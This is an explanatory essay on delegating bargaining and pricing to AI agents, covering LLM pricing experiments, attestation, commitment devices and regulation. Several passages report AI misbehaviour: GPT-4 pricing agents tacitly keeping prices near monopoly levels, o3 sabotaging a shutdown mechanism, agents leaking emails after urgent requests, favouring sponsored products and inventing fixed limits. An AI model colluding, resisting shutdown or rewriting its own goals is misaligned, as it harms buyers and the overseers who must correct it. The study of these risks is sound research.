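*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024, last revised August 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a prompt can soften competition. Two firms sold similar products for 300 periods, and a separate copy of GPT-4 set each firm's price. The agents could not communicate. After each period, each agent saw both prices and its own firm's sales and profit, and wrote notes to itself for the next period.

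Every prompt told the agent that its top priority was the user's long-run profit. One version, the profit prompt, added that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". The other, the undercutting prompt, invited risky or aggressive experiments and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Agents with the profit prompt already had this information, and all 20 stated it when asked.

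The table shows average prices and profits per firm over the last 50 periods. Ordinary competition here means the equilibrium when the firms meet only once.

| Market | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary competition (theory) | 1.47 | 22.3 |
| Both firms use the undercutting prompt | 1.69 | 28.6 |
| Both firms use the profit prompt | Higher, sometimes above the monopoly price | Close to monopoly profit |
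| Monopoly (theory) | 1.92 | 33.8 |

Prices stayed well above the competitive level under both prompts, and under the profit prompt they came close to or exceeded what a cartel would charge. Both prompts state the principal's true goal, so neither gives the agent a distorted objective in the strict sense. An owner could still choose the profit prompt for its effect on the rival, just as the firms studied by Askenazi-Golan and colleagues could choose a slow pricing algorithm.

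Fish and colleagues also estimated how agents responded to each other's prices. The estimates imply that if a rival raised its price by 10 cents and kept it there, an agent with the profit prompt would eventually add about 2 cents, and one with the undercutting prompt about 0.3 cents. A few words of general advice therefore had an effect similar to that in Miller and Pazgal's model, where owners changed how strongly their managers followed the rival's price by tying their pay to the rival's profit.

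Agents with the profit prompt also wrote more often about avoiding price wars. To test whether this affected their prices, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. This raised the agent's next price by about 0.04. Notes about undercutting the competitor lowered it by about as much.

When one firm used the profit prompt and the other used the undercutting prompt, the undercutting firm charged less and earned more. Its rival never saw the undercutting prompt, but it responded to the resulting prices by charging less than it would have against another agent with the profit prompt, as the theory of strategic complements predicts.

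The reported test compares two firms within one market, so it doesn't show which prompt an owner should choose. For that, she needs to know what each prompt would earn her against the same rival. In the earlier example of price competition, a lone owner who softened her agent also earned less than her rival, but more than she would have earned with a faithful agent.

Instructions also do not always have the effect a principal expects. Firms that care less about the future should find it harder to keep prices high, so Fish and colleagues told agents with the undercutting prompt that earlier profit is always better than later profit. The average price was 1.69 with and without this advice. Agents that received it were 1.8 times as likely to express concern about price wars in their notes. Fish and colleagues speculate that mentioning the future made the model consider the future more.

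The main experiments date from late 2023 and early 2024. In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the profit-prompt experiment with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. The average price was 1.79, and profits were about 43% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. In a 2025 follow-up with other co-authors, they found the same tendency, to varying degrees, in Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models. They also cite an experiment by Andon Labs (2026) in which models that could message each other did so to collude.

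Bidding agents are also sensitive to wording. In first-price auctions between two bidders who valued the item equally, Fish and colleagues reminded some agents that lower bids mean higher profits when they win. These agents earned an average of 11.5% of the item's value per auction. Others, reminded that higher bids win more often, earned 0.6%.

### Whether people choose a stance to influence rivals

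People who ask for an aggressive agent may simply be aggressive themselves, like voters who elect a tough negotiator. *Agentic Interactions* finds that people's personalities carry over into the agents they instruct, and that people differ widely in how well they can get an agent to pursue their own objective. So some prompts will accidentally differ from the principal's true aims.

People can gain from delegating to an AI agent for reasons other than strategic delegation. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Groups whose members could hand their turns to an AI delegate gained more than groups without AI, although the difference was no longer significant after a correction for multiple tests. About half of the advantage went to people who did not use the delegate, because the delegates made them better offers, proposing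 trades that helped both sides.

Data from companies are also inconclusive. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Adams and others, which found that firms that adopted AI pricing increased their markups faster. Those firms might have had good software, prompts to compete softly or more room to raise prices, and we can't tell from the markups alone what instructions the software was given.

Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, use a theoretical model that treats the design of agents as a game between the people the agents serve, and show that its equilibria can be bad for everyone. But none of these experiments let principals on both sides see each other's settings and then revise their own, so there is no evidence yet that people distort language-model agents to influence rivals, or that rivals respond by changing their own agents.

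Potters and Yang's experiment could be adapted to test whether people distort their agents' settings to influence the other side. Two people would each set their agent's patience or walk-away price. In some rounds both would see the other's setting before the agents began, and in others the settings would stay secret. Each would also bargain without an agent, to show what a faithful agent would do. If people's settings differed more from their own bargaining when the settings were visible, they would probably be trying to influence the other side.

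## Whether a faithful agent is a losing choice

The claim that people will distort AI agents to influence rivals rests mostly on theory. Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh sketch the argument in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describing a "preference selection game" in which people choose their agents' objectives almost freely and the agents then bargain. They warn that this game could become a race to the bottom that destroys the gains from trade.

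Written out in full, the argument has six steps:

1. AI agents act for different principals whose interests conflict.
2. Other parties can learn an agent's objective.
3. The objective stays fixed while the agents deal with each other.
4. Some distorted objective then earns the principal more than a faithful one.
5. Principals will therefore not keep their agents faithful.
6. When they all distort, they may all end up worse off.

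AI agents already compete for different principals, for example in advertising auctions. But the theory also assumes that each agent plays its best reply, which language models may not do. A distorted objective gains nothing against an agent that cooperates whatever its rival does. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), agents playing a quantity-setting game tended to cooperate instead of settling on a Nash equilibrium, although the results depended on the prompts and models.

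### Not a best reply, but not dominated

A choice is dominated if some other choice does better whatever the rivals do. The theory of strategic delegation supports a weaker conclusion about faithful agents. Heifetz and colleagues proved that in almost every game some distortion does better than none against an undistorted opponent, so two faithful agents are rarely an equilibrium, but the best distortion depends on the rival.

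The table shows the first owner's profit in the quantity example, in units of 1/900. Her true unit cost is 1/2.

| Cost the rival's manager acts on | Her manager is honest | Her manager acts on 2/5 | Her best choice of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (honest) | 25 | 28 | 0.375 |
| 0.4 | 16 | 18 | 0.400 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 4 | 0.450 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.475 |
| 0 | 0 | −2 | 0.500 (honest) |

An honest manager is best against a rival who treats production as free, because the price falls to the first firm's true cost and an honest manager stops producing. But a rival owner would have little reason to go that far. If she expects the first manager to act on a cost between 0 and 1/2, the best cost for her own manager to act on is never below 3/8. The first owner does better with some distortion than with an honest manager if the rival owner reasons this way.

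In bargaining, a faithful agent can be the better choice even against a sensible rival. In the example where each side could exaggerate its limit by 21, a buyer facing a seller who exaggerated earned 9.5 by being honest and nothing by exaggerating too. Exaggerating is the better choice for the buyer only if the chance that the seller exaggerates is below about 52%.

Making the agent more patient always helped in Rubinstein's model, so a faithful agent is dominated there. In the game with the two self-driving cars, by contrast, no false objective helped.

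### What a rival can verify

Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* (Center on Long-Term Risk) surveys how advanced AI systems might make commitments that others believe. They could have designs that others can read, or build a much more powerful system to judge whether each of them is sincere. They could also rely on chains of agents that trust one another, simple automatic devices, reputation or strategic delegation.

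Leskelä doubts that delegation would add much, because a delegate that differs from its principal only in its goals may be just as hard for others to understand. The objection is strongest when the principal is itself an AI system, which is the case Leskelä has in mind. A human principal's software agent could be easier to understand than the human, because others might be able to read its prompt or test a copy.

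A seller could publish her agent's prompt, but she might secretly use a different one. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) warns that people may claim to run one kind of agent while running another.

Attestation is meant to solve this problem. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines it as a verifiable claim that the other side can use without trusting whoever issued it. Its examples for agents are the model version, capability limits, permissions and guardrails. They don't include the objective.

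An attestation could still cover what shapes an agent's objective. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes a system that lets a user verify the agent's code, its models, any add-on files that adjust them, and the user's inputs. The proof goes to the agent's own user, but a principal who wants to influence a rival would have to give it to the rival. Before the agent runs, *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) checks a hash of the system prompt, a short fingerprint that changes if the text does. But the check happens inside the same program and produces no signed report for outsiders.

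Even with a signed report, the rival would need to read the prompt, and a principal with a faithful agent would often rather keep it secret. The car owner can safely publish a prompt that sets a minimum price of $6,000. If her agent were faithful, buyers who read its prompt would learn that she would accept almost anything, and they would offer very little. Buyers may therefore suspect that a seller who hides her prompt has an agent that will accept a low price.

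The prompt also does not determine how the agent behaves. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) reports experiments in which Claude kept cooperating even when its prompt encouraged selfishness. All the models tested cooperated much more when prompted in English than in Vietnamese.

If the model's weights are public, a rival could run a copy and see which offers it accepts, but would still need the prompt and any later training. Predicting the model's choices by reading the weights directly is much harder. Leskelä notes that nobody could predict a salamander's next action from a snapshot of the connections in its brain.

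Short programs are easier to understand. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models write strategies as Python code and read each other's code before playing. The best models scored above 85% on a test of reasoning about such programs. A principal could therefore have a short program make the decisions she wants the rival to predict. Leskelä points out that such simple devices are easy to verify but too rigid for complicated agreements. So it is much easier to prove that an agent has a price floor than that it is generally tough.

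A rival could also infer an agent's objective from its behaviour. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* trained software to recognize four standard strategies, such as always defecting, in records of play. However, Leskelä observes that an agent with long-term plans may behave honestly while little is at stake and cheat later.

### Whether the rival's agent responds to proof

Proof of an objective helps the principal only if the other side responds to it. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested how ten models responded to a related kind of proof. Each model acted for an inventor and decided how much to tell a buyer's agent about an invention. In some versions, the prompt said the talks were taking place in a sealed computing environment that would delete everything if there was no deal. The agent could sometimes also call a tool to check this.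 The table shows the agents' average disclosure over 2,000 runs, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

| What the agent was told | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| The environment is not sealed | 0.303 |
| The environment is sealed | 0.445 |
| The environment is sealed, and the check passes | 0.468 |
| The environment is sealed, but the check fails | 0.091 |

All ten models disclosed less when the check failed than when there was no check. When the check passed, seven disclosed more and three less. Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-4o's fell by about 71%.

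The simulated check concerned the environment, not another agent's objective. Still, the unsupported claim increased disclosure by 0.142, and the proof added only 0.023. If agents respond to claims about objectives in the same way, a principal could get most of the benefit of distorting her agent by lying about its objective instead. Developers would then have a reason to make their models more sceptical.

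The other side may also refuse to examine the proof. Leskelä expects AI systems to commit to cooperation more easily than to threats, because the target of a threat has no reason to help verify it. A buyer gains nothing by confirming that a seller's agent has a high price floor, but a shop would gladly confirm that a competitor's pricing agent is slow to undercut. Verification that needs both sides' help may therefore favour distortions that benefit both principals, including those that raise prices for customers.

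A distorted objective can sometimes help a user even if the rival never verifies it. In Kolumbus and Nisan's users' game, one user could gain by giving their agent a false setting because the other agent learned from the resulting play. The argument against faithful agents is therefore more convincing for software that competes repeatedly, such as advertising agents, than for a single negotiation.

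### Whether the objective stays fixed

An attestation shows which agent was running at a given moment, but the owner can freely change the prompt a second later. She can also bypass the agent, for example by phoning the $5,500 buyer after the agent has refused the offer. As in the earlier models of renegotiation, a rival who expects this has no reason to give way.

A principal may also be able to replace the whole agent. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) describes a game in which each player chooses a model from a portfolio in every round, weighing the result against the cost of running that model. Choosing a tough model in one round does not commit a player to using it in the next.

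Hammond and colleagues point out that some commitments may be credible only if people cannot intervene, which gives principals a reason to hand over more control. But people who can intervene sometimes don't. In 2003, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane, killing both people on board. The operators had a minute to override the system but trusted it. A rival who expects a principal to leave her agent alone may treat its objective as fixed even if she could change it.

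People who fix an agent's behaviour in advance do not necessarily make it tough. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which people acted more fairly in bargaining games when they played through a programmed agent. The review suggests that delegation works as a commitment because people cannot adjust to the other side's moves during the game.

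### Committing without a false objective

A capable faithful agent might be able to make the commitment itself. In the quantity example, a faithful agent that visibly binds itself to produce 1/4 earns its owner 28.1, the same as the best distorted objective would. In the price example, one that binds itself to a price of 0.714 earns its owner as much as the best false cost would. A faithful agent earns its owner less than a distorted one in these examples only if it cannot bind itself.

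*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes one way to bind an agent without controlling or inspecting its objective. The agent runs inside a sealed program called the Airlock, which both parties can check before they sign a contract. To act, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action respects the contract. A small program checks the proof, and the action goes ahead only if the proof is correct.

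In one example, a travel agency's agent arranges a trip for a family. The contract limits spending to €2,000 and requires hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. The agent tries to book an unrated hotel that pays the agency a commission. The Airlock blocks the booking because the agent cannot prove that the hotel meets the rating requirement. This check does not depend on why the agent chose the hotel.

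A principal can use the same system to bind her own agent. The car owner could write a contract that forbids any sale below $6,000 before a certain date, and give the agent her true payoff as its objective. She could still sell the car outside the Airlock, so the Airlock would also have to hold the car's ownership papers.

Ondras, in *Lean-Verified Handshake*, describes a similar device, a wrapper that binds agents to their promises without requiring them to read each other's code. Sun, Crapis and colleagues, in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, note that cryptographic commitment devices are already in use, whereas other commitment mechanisms can be vulnerable to manipulation by users or mediators.

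If two faithful agents used these devices to commit to fixed outputs at the same moment, neither could influence the other. Each would produce 1/6 and each owner would earn 25, instead of the 18 each earns when both owners distort their agents' objectives. If one agent commits first, its owner earns 28.1 and the other owner earns 14.1, so the agents may race to commit. Hammond and colleagues warn that such races could leave parties with incompatible commitments or lead to conflict.

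A commitment to specific actions is also less flexible than a distorted objective. A price floor is easy to write down, but a seller who wants an agent to be tough about delivery dates, warranties and unexpected requests would need a much longer contract. Ciliberto and colleagues let the parties appoint an expert, such as a particular AI model with a fixed prompt, to judge matters that no formula covers. They acknowledge that enforcement cannot fix a contract with the wrong terms.

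Hadfield and Koh suggest that an AI agent might instead change its own objective, giving its future self different preferences because they would serve its current goals better. A faithful agent could therefore choose a distorted objective for itself, and the principal might not be able to change it back. Hadfield and Koh cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a mechanism meant to shut it down.

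A faithful agent also does not have to tell the other side everything. *Loyal Agents* (2026) argues that training models to be helpful, harmless and honest does not specify how they should protect a principal's strategic interests while sharing the information a task requires. It proposes training them to be loyal, defined in terms of controlling information.

If an agent already bargains strategically, giving it a false objective can backfire. In the earlier example with hidden limits, a buyer with a value of 100 did best to set a limit of 75. Suppose her agent is capable of working this out, but she tells it that her value is only 75. The agent then sets a limit of about 58. If the seller's cost is 60 and the seller's limit is 65, she loses a purchase that would have gained her 30.

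### What an aligned agent would do

Whether strategic delegation produces a misaligned agent depends on what alignment means. The salesman who refuses $5,500 is aligned with the owner's instructions but not with her true payoff. He may still be aligned with what she would want after thinking it through, because on average the floor earns her more than it costs.

Sourbut and colleagues measure an agent's alignment with its principal by putting their payoffs on a common scale and comparing them. The score runs from 0 for opposite preferences to 1 for identical ones. In one version, which measures payoffs from their average and uses straight-line distance, the stubborn agent in Schelling's game scores about 0.60. Yet the principal's payoff is 5 with that agent and only 1 with a faithful agent, whose alignment score is 1.

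Sourbut and colleagues argue that good outcomes generally require agents that are faithful to their principals, can cooperate with each other and are competent at both. They do not ask whether principals would want faithful agents.

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish two other kinds of alignment. An AI system is directly aligned if it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, even if this harms other people. It is socially aligned if its goals take into account everyone it affects.

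They break direct alignment into three steps. The principal works out her goals, she conveys them to the agent, and the agent turns them into the actions she wants. They also treat goals and actions as two descriptions of the same thing, since in a given environment an agent's goals determine what it does. In strategic delegation, the agent's goals also change the environment, because rivals respond to them. The principal may therefore get the best result by giving the agent goals that differ from her own.

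| Agent | Follows its instructions? | Has the principal's true payoff? | Would the principal still want it on reflection? | Is the total gain larger than with faithful agents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesman with a price floor | Yes | No | Yes, on average | No, because some sales fail |
| Manager paid for sales, when firms choose quantities | Yes | No | Yes if the rival does the same, though both owners would prefer that neither did | Yes, because buyers gain more than owners lose |
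| Manager given a false cost, when firms choose prices | Yes | No | Yes | No, because buyers lose more than owners gain |
| AI agent that unasked calls a flexible target "non-negotiable" | No | No | Only if it got her a better deal | Unclear |

An agent can therefore be faithful without being socially aligned, and a distorted agent can benefit society more than a faithful one. Korinek and Balwit argue that social alignment will generally require external rules, because it involves conflicts between an individual's goals and those of a group.

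### Users, firms and developers

Users may give their agents distorted instructions for reasons unrelated to rivals. In an example from *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (2024), someone slightly prefers a funny email to a professional one, but her AI agent leans towards professional ones. The agent chooses the funny email only if she rates her preference for humour above 0.8, so she should exaggerate it. But if the agent could also write an email that combined the two, she might do better by claiming only a moderate preference. Since she does not know which emails the agent is considering, exaggerating could get her a worse email.

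A firm that offers a negotiating agent can write hidden instructions that apply to all its users, and it may be better placed than a single user to make the agent's toughness believable. Like the insurance company in Schelling's example, it has a reputation to protect in later negotiations, so it may refuse to soften the agent for one customer who regrets a lost deal. But it could also use hidden instructions to favour its own products, and neither the user nor the other side could easily tell which kind of distortion it had chosen.

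Developers can distort agents through training, and doing so affects people on both sides of a negotiation. *Who Is Really Playing?* (2026) treats models that advise many users as the real players. When the models choose their advice once and can advise each role differently, the overall outcomes are exactly the Nash equilibria of the game the users face.

A developer that gives every copy of its model the same disposition faces a different choice. Suppose it trains all its bargaining agents to exaggerate by 21, while other developers' agents are honest. Its users gain 30.5 instead of 20 when they meet another developer's agent, but nothing when they meet another copy of the same model. If the developer serves the same share of buyers as of sellers, exaggeration raises its users' average gain only if that share is below about 34%.

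Whether all the principals end up worse off, as Hadfield and Koh fear, depends on what they are competing over. If both sides of a negotiation give their agents exaggerated limits, they can lose the deal. But two patient agents still agree at once, and when two firms both use agents that price less aggressively, both earn higher profits. Principals can choose almost any objective, so they can also write conditional contracts, like those Fershtman, Judd and Kalai studied, which can leave both better off.

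If agents could recognize copies of the same model, a developer with a large market share could make its agents tough with other developers' agents but honest with each other. In the bargaining example, its users would then gain 30.5 against other developers' honest agents and 20 against each other. If the agents set prices, recognizing each other could help them keep prices high at their customers' expense.

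## Rules that reduce the gain from distortion

Giving an agent a distorted objective benefits its principal if other parties can learn the objective, expect it to last and change their behaviour because of it. Lawmakers, marketplaces and software developers can weaken any of these conditions. They can also restrict the objectives, or design markets where no one gains from false reports. But some distortions benefit people outside the contest, so a rule that removed all distortions would also do harm.

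### Why one rule does not fit every market

In the quantity example, owners who reward sales make their firms produce more, so buyers pay less. In the price example, owners inflate their managers' costs, so buyers pay more. The table shows what would change if a regulator could make every agent faithful.

| | Firms choose quantities | Firms choose prices |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Rises from 0.600 to 0.667 | Falls from 0.727 to 0.667 |
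| Owners' combined profit | Up 39% | Down 4% |
| Buyers' surplus | Down 31% | Up 10% |
| Total surplus | Down 7% | Up 2% |

In the quantity market, the regulator would rescue the owners from their prisoner's dilemma at the buyers' expense.

A regulator could instead ban only instructions that soften competition, such as a reward for the rival's profit. That would benefit buyers in both examples, but the same instruction can either soften or intensify competition, as a manager's optimism about demand can. Instructions that intensify competition can also harm buyers, because a firm with low costs can use them to drive out its rival and may raise its price once the rival has left permanently.

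Restrictions are easier to justify in bargaining between one buyer and one seller, because tough agents may prevent a deal and don't benefit third parties.

### Keeping instructions from rivals

If rivals cannot see an owner's instructions, she usually has no reason to distort them when both sides choose at the same time. A rule that kept these instructions confidential between competitors would therefore help buyers where firms set prices and hurt them where firms choose quantities. Regulators would still need access to the instructions to detect collusion.

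The US case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, led to a similar arrangement for data. Under a November 2025 court judgment, described in a May 2026 Justice Department speech (Glad, in *Acting Deputy Assistant Attorney General for Criminal Enforcement Daniel Glad Delivers Remarks*), RealPage may use only rental data at least 12 months old and may not report rents for any area smaller than a state. A court-appointed monitor oversees its compliance. These terms make it harder for a landlord to learn how a competitor's software is behaving now, but they do not cover the instructions landlords give the software.

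A 2024 UK law lets the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) test firms' algorithms directly, according to *Practical Tips for Businesses*, a guide by the law firm Paul Weiss.

Jain and Kiran (2025), in *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, propose that firms disclose the prompts of language models that set prices. They had two Gemini agents choose how much of each of two products to make. With a neutral prompt about efficiency, each agent specialised in a different product after two rounds. With an aggressive prompt, they had only partly specialised after five. The test was very small and does not show what buyers would have paid, but it suggests that a regulator could not identify harmful prompts just by looking for hostile or collusive language.

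Jain and Kiran do not say who should see the prompts. If firms had to publish them, an owner in a market where firms compete on price could use a soft prompt to encourage her rival to raise its prices. American companies' use of revenue targets after the 2006 pay-disclosure rule suggests that a rule meant to inform outsiders can also help firms make commitments. Requiring firms to disclose prompts only to a regulator would avoid this.

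Confidentiality would also have to be compulsory to reduce the gain from distortion. An owner who wants to influence a rival will choose to reveal her instructions, so a right to keep them secret would not stop her. Even a ban on revealing them would leave some gain, because rivals can learn how her agent behaves through repeated play. Fish and colleagues' pricing agents kept prices high without seeing each other's prompts.

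Agents may also reveal secrets. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* (Cheong, Hua and colleagues) cites a test in which agents disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive personal information after someone other than their owner made a request sound urgent. A competitor might extract a price floor in the same way.

Sellers can sometimes estimate a buyer's limit from her personal data, without seeing her agent's instructions. Maryland restricted some kinds of personalised pricing in 2026, according to CCIA (2026), a technology industry group. In November, New York City's council approved a ban on using personal data to charge customers different prices for the same goods (Law360's *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing*). Such rules protect a buyer with a faithful agent, because a seller who knew her limit could charge her almost that much.

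### What openness is good for

Secrecy can also prevent cooperation. The flexible lawyers in the divorce example could cooperate only because each knew what kind of lawyer the other was. Programs that read each other's code, and countries that agree to settle a dispute without armies, need the same openness. Openness can also let customers and researchers notice harm that a regulator with a limited budget would miss.

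A marketplace could let agents show each other conditional promises to cooperate, but not their price limits. It would still have to consider whom the cooperation harms, since two retailers could use the same kind of promise to keep prices high.

Standards for identifying agents already determine some of what others can see about them. The best known is the Agent2Agent protocol, which Google launched in 2025 and later handed to the Linux Foundation. Each agent publishes an "agent card", a short file listing its name, provider, web address, skills and connection details. The provider can sign the card so that others can verify it. The card has no standard field for the agent's objective, its limits or its principal's true payoff, so a rival can learn from it whom it is dealing with but not how tough the agent will be.

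The protocol allows extensions, so a group of firms could add a field for a price floor. Where firms compete on price, a signed declaration that an agent does not undercut would help them soften competition. Whoever maintains such a standard therefore needs to consider competition law as well as security.

A lasting identity has mixed effects even without such a field. A marketplace can use it to exclude agents that lie, and a seller can use it to build a reputation for never going below her floor. Kolt names visibility, inclusivity and liability as three principles for governing AI agents, and argues that all three need new technical and legal infrastructure.

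### Letting principals change their minds

If a principal can overrule her agent at any time, rivals have less reason to give way to it. A rule could therefore guarantee every principal the right to change her agent's instructions, and forbid contracts or devices that prevent her from doing so.

In Cai and Cont's worked example, if nobody could trust the seller's price floor, she would lose the extra gain it gives her, the buyer's gain would more than double, and the floor would no longer cause negotiations to fail.

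Traditional agency law already tends to reduce the gain from distortion. Kolt quotes its standard American definition, under which an agent acts "subject to the principal's control". With some exceptions, a principal can generally withdraw an agent's authority even after promising not to, although she may owe compensation. But she can still bind herself by contract with the other side or, as Schelling's house buyer did with his bet, with a third party.

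A formal right to override an agent may have little effect in practice. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), the Third Circuit considered a complaint that Atlantic City casino hotels had fixed room rates through shared software. Everyone agreed that the hotels could reject the software's recommendations. But the guests who sued allege that the supplier told hotels to do so only in times of "need and extreme circumstances" and scored them on how often they rejected recommendations. The hotels allegedly accepted 90% of them.

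A regulator could count how often users override their agents, but a low number is hard to interpret because the agents' recommendations may simply be good. If pricing software usually finds the most profitable price, a hotel has little reason to overrule it.

The guarantee would also prevent useful commitments. In the central bank example, a government that could overrule its banker at any time would return to 4% inflation.

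### Why approval can make an agent tougher

Many people want a human to approve whatever an AI agent agrees to. This ratification step lets the principal reject a deal that her agent has accepted, so the other side has another person to satisfy. A right to override the agent's refusals instead lets her accept a deal that her agent would reject.

Suppose two agents agree to sell the car for $5,000, and the owner must approve the sale. The buyer could find an identical car at the same price, but starting again would take $500 worth of time. The owner can send her agent back to ask for $5,400, and the buyer is better off paying. An approval step can also bring back the price floor. If the owner's firm has a committee that meets once a month and approves only sales above $6,000, the agent can point to a limit it cannot change, much as Putnam's negotiators can point to a legislature at home.

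A marketplace could limit this by requiring a yes or no within an hour and treating silence as approval. It could also require agents to report the offers they refuse. The American Bar Association's model rules similarly require a lawyer to tell a client promptly about a settlement offer, unless the client has already said which offers are unacceptable. A client can therefore still set a floor in advance. Without that exception, the car's owner would hear about the $5,500 buyer before the buyer left, and could take his $2,750.

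### Caps on bonuses and instructions

A regulator could also limit how far an agent's objective may differ from the principal's true payoff. In the quantity example, owners in equilibrium put a 20% weight on revenue in the manager's reward. If the regulator capped that weight at 10%, both owners would choose 10%. Each would earn 22 instead of 18, and buyers' surplus would fall from 72 to 60.5.

Owners could easily get around this cap. A manager who acts on a unit cost of 0.45 and overestimates what buyers will pay by 0.05 produces the same amount as one who acts on a cost of 0.40. Dube's result on limits points to a similar problem. Users gain by misreporting whenever a false report can restore the action the limit was meant to prevent.

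Existing caps have other purposes. The EU, for example, limits bankers' bonuses relative to their salaries to discourage excessive risk-taking. This restricts the size of a bonus, but a bank can still base the whole bonus on market share.

### Loyalty and honest dealing

Cheong and colleagues summarise the duties that American law places on human agents. An agent must act only for the principal, follow lawful instructions, take reasonable care and keep the principal informed. These duties do not prevent strategic delegation, because the salesman who refuses $5,500 on his employer's instructions is loyal and obedient.

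A duty of loyalty would instead restrain the companies behind the agent. In *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, Stocker and Lehr (2025) call developers, platforms and advertisers that influence a user's agent "shadow principals". Cheong and colleagues cite a test in which most of 23 language models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. A user whose agent favours its developer's partners gets none of the benefit of strategic delegation and may not know why she is paying more.

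Cheong and colleagues doubt that existing agency law can solve this. An AI agent has no money or reputation to lose, so the threat of a lawsuit does not deter it. Its developer, the company that hosts it and its user all shape its behaviour, so it is hard to tell who caused a breach. Cheong and colleagues propose new rules that would spread liability among these companies. Stocker and Lehr want ways to measure the bargains that agents reach, which could reveal an agent that consistently gets its users worse deals from certain sellers.

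Loyalty to its owner can also make a distorted agent more effective. A price floor is of little use if a buyer can trick the agent into ignoring it, so an agent that obeys only its owner is a more believable hard bargainer.

Rules against lying would address a different part of the problem. Human agents are personally liable for misrepresentation, and their principals may be too. But negotiators have some freedom to bluff, and the American Bar Association's rules for lawyers do not ordinarily treat a statement about what settlement a client would accept as a statement of material fact. A penalty for lying about such limits would therefore be stricter than what lawyers face now.

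Such a penalty would have to be large, since most bluffs would go unpunished. In the earlier bargaining example, a buyer who understates her limit by 20 pays 10 less. If a marketplace checks one negotiation in ten, the fine must exceed 100 to make honesty the better choice. Checking software agents could be cheaper than checking people. Glad points out that every query to a pricing assistant based on a language model leaves a log.

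A marketplace that penalizes agents for false claims can only compare what an agent claimed with what its user told it. If a buyer enters a false limit of 80, her agent repeats it honestly and passes the check. The penalty would catch agents that invent limits, like those in the tests by Pan and colleagues that turned a flexible target into a fixed requirement, but it would miss a principal who gives the agent a distorted objective.

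Cai and Cont worried that sellers would claim false price floors until nobody believed real ones. If marketplaces punish invented floors, buyers have more reason to believe the remaining ones, and a seller could gain more from giving her agent a real floor.

### Markets where honesty pays

A platform can try to choose rules that make honest reporting each user's best choice. Suppose again that a buyer's value and a seller's cost are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and neither user can see the other's number. If the agents set the price halfway between the two limits, both users exaggerate and together lose 16% of the possible gain. The table compares this rule with three others.

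| Rule | Is honesty best? | Share of the gain lost | Cost to the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the difference between the users' limits | No | 16% | None |
| Platform exaggerates for both users, then splits the difference | Yes, if the other user is honest | 16% | None |
| Trade at a fixed price of 50 or not at all | Yes, always | 25% | None |
| Buyer pays the seller's cost, and seller receives the buyer's value | Yes, always | 0% | 16.7 per negotiation on average |

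Under the second rule, a buyer who reports a value of 100 gets a limit of 75, which she would have chosen herself. She has no reason to lie, but the same deals still fail. In this example, no scheme that people would join voluntarily can lose less than 16% without outside money.

Under the fixed price and the subsidised rule, a user's best report does not depend on what the other user does. These rules therefore also remove the gain from commitment, since a seller who visibly locks in a false cost cannot make the buyer's report more generous. Under the second rule, locking in a false cost might have that effect, because honesty is the buyer's best reply only if the seller is honest.

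The subsidised rule costs the platform as much as the entire gain from trade, and users could collude to claim a larger subsidy. The fixed price costs the platform little and is hard to manipulate, but someone has to choose the right price.

The agents people use can also undermine a rule that rewards honesty. Bidding honestly is the best strategy in a second-price auction, but Kolumbus and Nisan found that users of learning agents could gain by misreporting their values to those agents. A platform can avoid this by supplying a simple agent that bids exactly what its user reports. eBay has a similar system, in which the user enters a maximum and the software bids only as much as it needs to stay ahead. But platforms choose these rules themselves, and one that earns more when users overbid has little reason to adopt them.

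### Agreements to use faithful agents

Two owners who both distort their managers' objectives in the quantity example could agree to stop, which would raise each one's profit from 18 to 25. If they set contracts once a year, an owner who breaks the agreement earns 28.1 that year, and 18 a year afterwards if the agreement then collapses. She does better by keeping the agreement if she values next year's profit at about 31% or more of the same profit this year.

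An agreement not to distort agents' objectives is easier to verify than many other agreements, because an owner gains from a distortion only if her rival can see it.

In bargaining, a party does gain by secretly lying about its limit. So a buyer and a seller who promise each other honest limits would each be tempted to exaggerate, and neither can check what a good is worth to the other. Sealed programs and signed reports can prove which prompt an agent received, but not that the number in it is true. The two sides would do better to agree on something they can check, such as trading at an independent appraiser's price.

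Competitors are also more likely to make agreements that harm buyers. In the quantity market, a promise to stop rewarding sales raises the price that buyers pay. In the price market, a promise to use faithful agents would lower both prices and profits, so owners have no reason to make it. A court should therefore be suspicious if competing firms agree on their agents' objectives, even if they describe the agreement as a commitment to honesty.

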